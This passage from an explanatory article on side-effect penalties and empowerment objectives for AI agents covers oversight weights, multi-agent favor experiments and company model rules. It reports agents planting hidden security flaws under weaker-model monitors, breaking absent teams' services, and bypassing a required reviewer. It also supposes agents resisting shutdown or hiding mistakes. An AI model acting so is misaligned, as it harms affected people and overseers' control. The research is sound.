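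*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to writing code. The method takes code that people have written, selects the longest stretch to which a language model assigns a total probability above some threshold, and trains an assistant to write such stretches. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the assistant learns to write only the first two, because the third would lower the total probability from about 0.86 to 0.34. The assistant fills in the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the person. A programmer who wants something unusual in a routine passage would still have to notice the suggestion and reject it.

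### Whose options count

An assistant that gives its user more options may take options away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan.

A person's *empowerment* is the information her actions carry about what happens next. If a colleague has four equally likely room requests, her empowerment is 2 bits when each request gets her a different room and 0 when she gets the same room whatever she asks for. A variance penalty would favor always giving her the same room because that is more predictable, whereas an agent rewarded for her empowerment would favor letting her requests determine the room.

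The researchers then trained assistants to maximize only a user's empowerment, in grid worlds where boxes can block people's paths. A bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The loss is relative to a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, so a designer again has to choose a baseline. The simulated people followed fixed rules and didn't adapt to the assistant. Changing the objective greatly changed the rate on the same layouts. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, so a better objective might let an assistant help its user with less harm to others.

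Heitzig and Potham add up everyone's power in a way that favors the people with the least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose $\xi = 2$ and four people have 1 bit each. The sum is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. If one of them loses her bit, her term alone becomes 1, so no gain to the other three can make up for it. With more than three others, a large enough gain could. The manager's assistant would therefore have a strong reason not to leave a colleague with no choice at all.

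The formula doesn't specify whom to include. If the designer counts only the household, the robot has no reason to protect a visitor's options. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes in large applications about who counts as human.

### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

All of these designs still require a weight, which Overman and Bayati adjust while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, uses several overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer $i$ gives every possible action $a$ a score $q_i(a)$. The penalty is how far these scores differ from the scores of a cautious default $a_0$:

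$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\right|.$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda\Delta(a)$. Afterward it learns the loss $\ell$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one violation, so the weight stays level at a violation rate of 5%.

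Overman and Bayati prove that after step $t$, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. This holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary chooses them. But the extra term can take a long time to shrink. If $\bar\lambda = 2$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it is about 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 2,000.

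In one test, a coding agent worked on 300 real software problems and had secret instructions to insert a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. Ten weaker models reviewed the code.

| Selection rule | Problems where the chosen code had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
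| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate was close to the target, but the agent lost most of the benefit of its better solutions. In a text-based game, however, a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

The guarantee covers only what the designer counts as a loss, and it requires the default to be harmless. Suppose the designer counts every canceled task as a violation, and users cancel their own tasks on 20% of steps. If the target is 10%, the weight keeps rising, even if the agent does nothing, until the agent always chooses the default. The method picks each action by its current scores and doesn't plan to prevent future losses. Counting people's decisions as violations would therefore tend to keep the agent on the default rather than make it obstruct anyone, unless the scores favored obstruction. Overman and Bayati add that a limit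 on the average rate isn't well suited to extremely rare disasters.

### A penalty for harming absent colleagues

In the penalty experiment from *The Helpful Agent Problem*, one agent needs a change to a file that another agent owns. It is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The owner can still make the change as a favor. In the risky tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a safe alternative always exists.

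The researchers ran 200 risky tasks per condition with one model, GPT-6-Luna. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test of the absent teams' services.

| Condition | Tasks in which the owner did the favor | Favors that harmed an absent team |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty, with a running record of points lost | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Error reports naming the files responsible | 82.5% | 25.5% |
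| Error reports naming the exact code responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% |

The agents did harm in 68 of 155 favors without the penalty and in 34 of 141 with it. Harmless favors rose from 87 to 107, so the agents mostly learned to help more safely. In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a limit for every service in the repository, but with the penalty it created a separate limit for the service that needed it. In another task, though, the owner approved a safe change and then never made it.

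The error reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did. The penalty also came with information about past harm, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the penalty's effect came from the lost points. In a separate test, agents instructed to make only the changes needed for their own tasks stopped doing the favors entirely, and the agents who needed help then failed their tasks.

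The penalty applied to everyone in the shared channel, no matter who caused the failure. In this experiment the absent teams never changed anything, so only the agents' edits could break a test. In a real company, these agents would lose points if a team retired a service and left its old tests failing, so they would have a reason to stop the team from retiring it.

### What AI companies ask of their models

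AI companies also publish rules for their models. In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may disagree openly. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't do a task within the rules, it should report this rather than get around a safeguard.

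OpenAI's Model Spec addresses side effects more directly. Since September 2025, it has required models to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. They should minimize side effects that users or others affected would find unacceptable, especially irreversible ones, and tell people about them. They also may not make avoiding shutdown a goal of their own. The general penalty formulas include no test of whether people would find a side effect acceptable.

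Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, much as Nayebi ranks deference above task reward. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody could test whether a model follows it.

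For the other two companies, independent benchmarks offer indirect evidence. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had an explicit instruction to ask about ambiguous requests, but Claude Opus 4.6 acted before asking in 31.1% of those tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. In the main runs of *The Helpful Agent Problem*, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's risky favors harmed an absent team, compared with 25% to 50% for GPT-6-Luna. But in about 29% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still bypassed the reviewer meant to keep its changes under control.

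### Checks for a proposed penalty

A designer can run the following checks in simulation before giving a penalty to an agent. If the penalty rises in any of them, the designer should find out whether the agent could have prevented the rise by blocking, misleading or hurrying the person.

1. *Does it charge the agent for changes people make?* Have the agent stand idle while its owner eats the cake. A starting-state baseline fails this check, and so does an inferred preference for whole cakes.
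2. *Does it charge the agent when people use the result?* Have the agent rescue the vase, then let the owner take it home. A measure of the agent's own options can fail this check.
3. *Does it charge the agent for being corrected?* Have the owner pause the agent, change its instructions and switch it off for good, and give the agent a chance to hide its mistake from her each time. An agent rewarded for people's power may accept the pause and resist the permanent shutdown.
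4. *Does it charge the agent for people's unpredictability?* Have an owner who usually eats her cake give it away one evening. A variance penalty fails if her unusual choice costs the agent more than her usual one, and so does a baseline that averages over her past behavior.
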